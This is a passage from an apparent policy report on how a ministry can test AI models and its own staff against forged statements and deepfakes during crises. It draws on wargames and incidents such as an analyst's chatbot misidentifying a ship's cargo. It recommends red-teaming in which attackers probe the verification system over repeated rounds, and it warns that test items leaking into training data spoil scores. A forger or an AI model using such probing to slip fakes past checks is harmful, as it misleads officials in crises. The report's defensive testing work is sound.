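A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models they host without notice, and he stored the model's identifier with every answer. A ministry should do the same and repeat the whole test whenever the identifier changes. A short daily test can catch unannounced changes. An upgrade may also improve performance on one measure and worsen it on another. For example, a model that pays closer attention to sources' records could be more easily misled when a source label is forged.

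Good results in English may not carry over to Urdu or Korean, and an overall average can hide the problem. If 90% of the statements are in English with a 1% failure rate and the rest are in Urdu with a 20% failure rate, the average is only 2.9%. The team should report each language separately and have native speakers write the statements, since a threat translated from English does not read like one originally written in Urdu.

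Tools that examine video can have similar gaps. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 audit of detectors that had done well in a public competition. One was six times as likely to label a genuine video fake if it showed an East Asian face rather than a white one. In a crisis over Taiwan, that detector would have labeled many genuine statements as fake.

Forgers can also keep trying. If a system accepts 1% of fakes and each attempt is independent, a forger who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A forger who learns from each failure would do better. The ministry should therefore hire people to attack the system over several rounds, let them see its answers, and record how quickly their success rate rises. The ministry should also keep some test statements secret and out of the model's training data, or later scores may reflect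 memorization.

### Testing the staff as well

Automated tests are quick. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), an AI player took under a minute to finish a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an unfolding incident. A small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. A ministry can therefore run thousands of exercises with the model, but perhaps only a few dozen with its staff.

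But testing the model alone doesn't show how staff will handle its errors. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship earlier that year because an intelligence report said it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The story comes from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources, and the incident involved no forged statement. If the account is accurate, a test of the chatbot alone would have recorded one wrong answer, while only an exercise with staff could have shown whether the analyst would pass the error on and whether anyone would catch it in time.

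The best comparison is to give the same cases to the model alone, to staff alone and to staff using the model. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the first two, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China played by language models and by 48 teams of human experts. The ministry should deliberately make the system wrong in some cases to see how often staff overrule it.

Exercises with people can be large enough for careful comparisons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a 580-player wargame about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Few ministries could match that. Even if 48 teams all handled a forgery correctly, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Staff also know they are in an exercise, so they may be less calm in a real crisis.

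### Published exercises with fakes

Most published exercises use fake news videos rather than forged government threats or orders, but they are still the closest available evidence of how staff might react.

In a NATO experiment in late 2025, experienced military planners received a fabricated news video along with verified reports that there was no imminent threat. They ordered military action because of the video, according to Rauschenbach in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. Reality Defender made the video and sells software for detecting deepfakes, so it benefits from the result. Its account does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group that worked without the video. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account, so it is not independent confirmation.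 The result is a reason to run a better experiment, but it does not prove the company's claim that even the most skilled officers are vulnerable.

The US National Defense University ran an exercise in September 2023 in which students with long military or government careers spent more than 90 minutes playing staff at an intelligence agency. In the scenario, the agency had used a fictional AI detector to check a politically explosive video. The students learned that the detector might be faulty, and then that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seemed imminent. They went ahead with the intelligence and were wrong, and the president's adviser rebuked them.

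Brennan and colleagues include accounts by two of the players. The officer playing the senior analyst tried to gain time for human checks, but also to make sure that any mistake would count as "a tool failure and not an intelligence failure". Testing a model alone would not reveal that motive. She also thought the players' unfamiliarity with one another had slowed their decisions. This was one classroom session, so it can suggest problems to look for but cannot show how common they are.

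Other exercises concern what to tell the public. In a US government drill about a fake election video, no federal agency volunteered to lead the public response, ABC 17 News reported. In a workshop scenario from CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, fake videos show a radiation release near Denver. Residents keep demanding proof that the videos are fake even after several agencies have found no radiation, so the scenario is a useful model for the late-correction part of a test. In BFBS's *Fault lines*, a commercial training game, players suspect that a video of NATO troops shooting civilians is a deepfake but cannot say so publicly for at least four hours.

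False messages do not always cause escalation in exercises. King's College London ran simulations on social media in international crises in 2019 and 2020, and master's students took part in the first. According to a National Defense University seminar announcement, initial findings suggested that social media was less escalatory than people often suppose. The final report still warned that disinformation on Twitter could make some crises worse.

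A Malaysian exercise shows how poor design can spoil a test of verification. Officials and business representatives faced a simulated four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. Some opened investigations in the first phase but dropped them in the second because the next situation report contained no reply. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026), published by the think tank that organised the event, attributes this to a shortage of time and recommends a full day in future. In a test of forged statements, leaving queries unanswered would teach staff that calling the supposed source to check is pointless. The test team should therefore answer every query, even if only to say that nobody picked up the phone.
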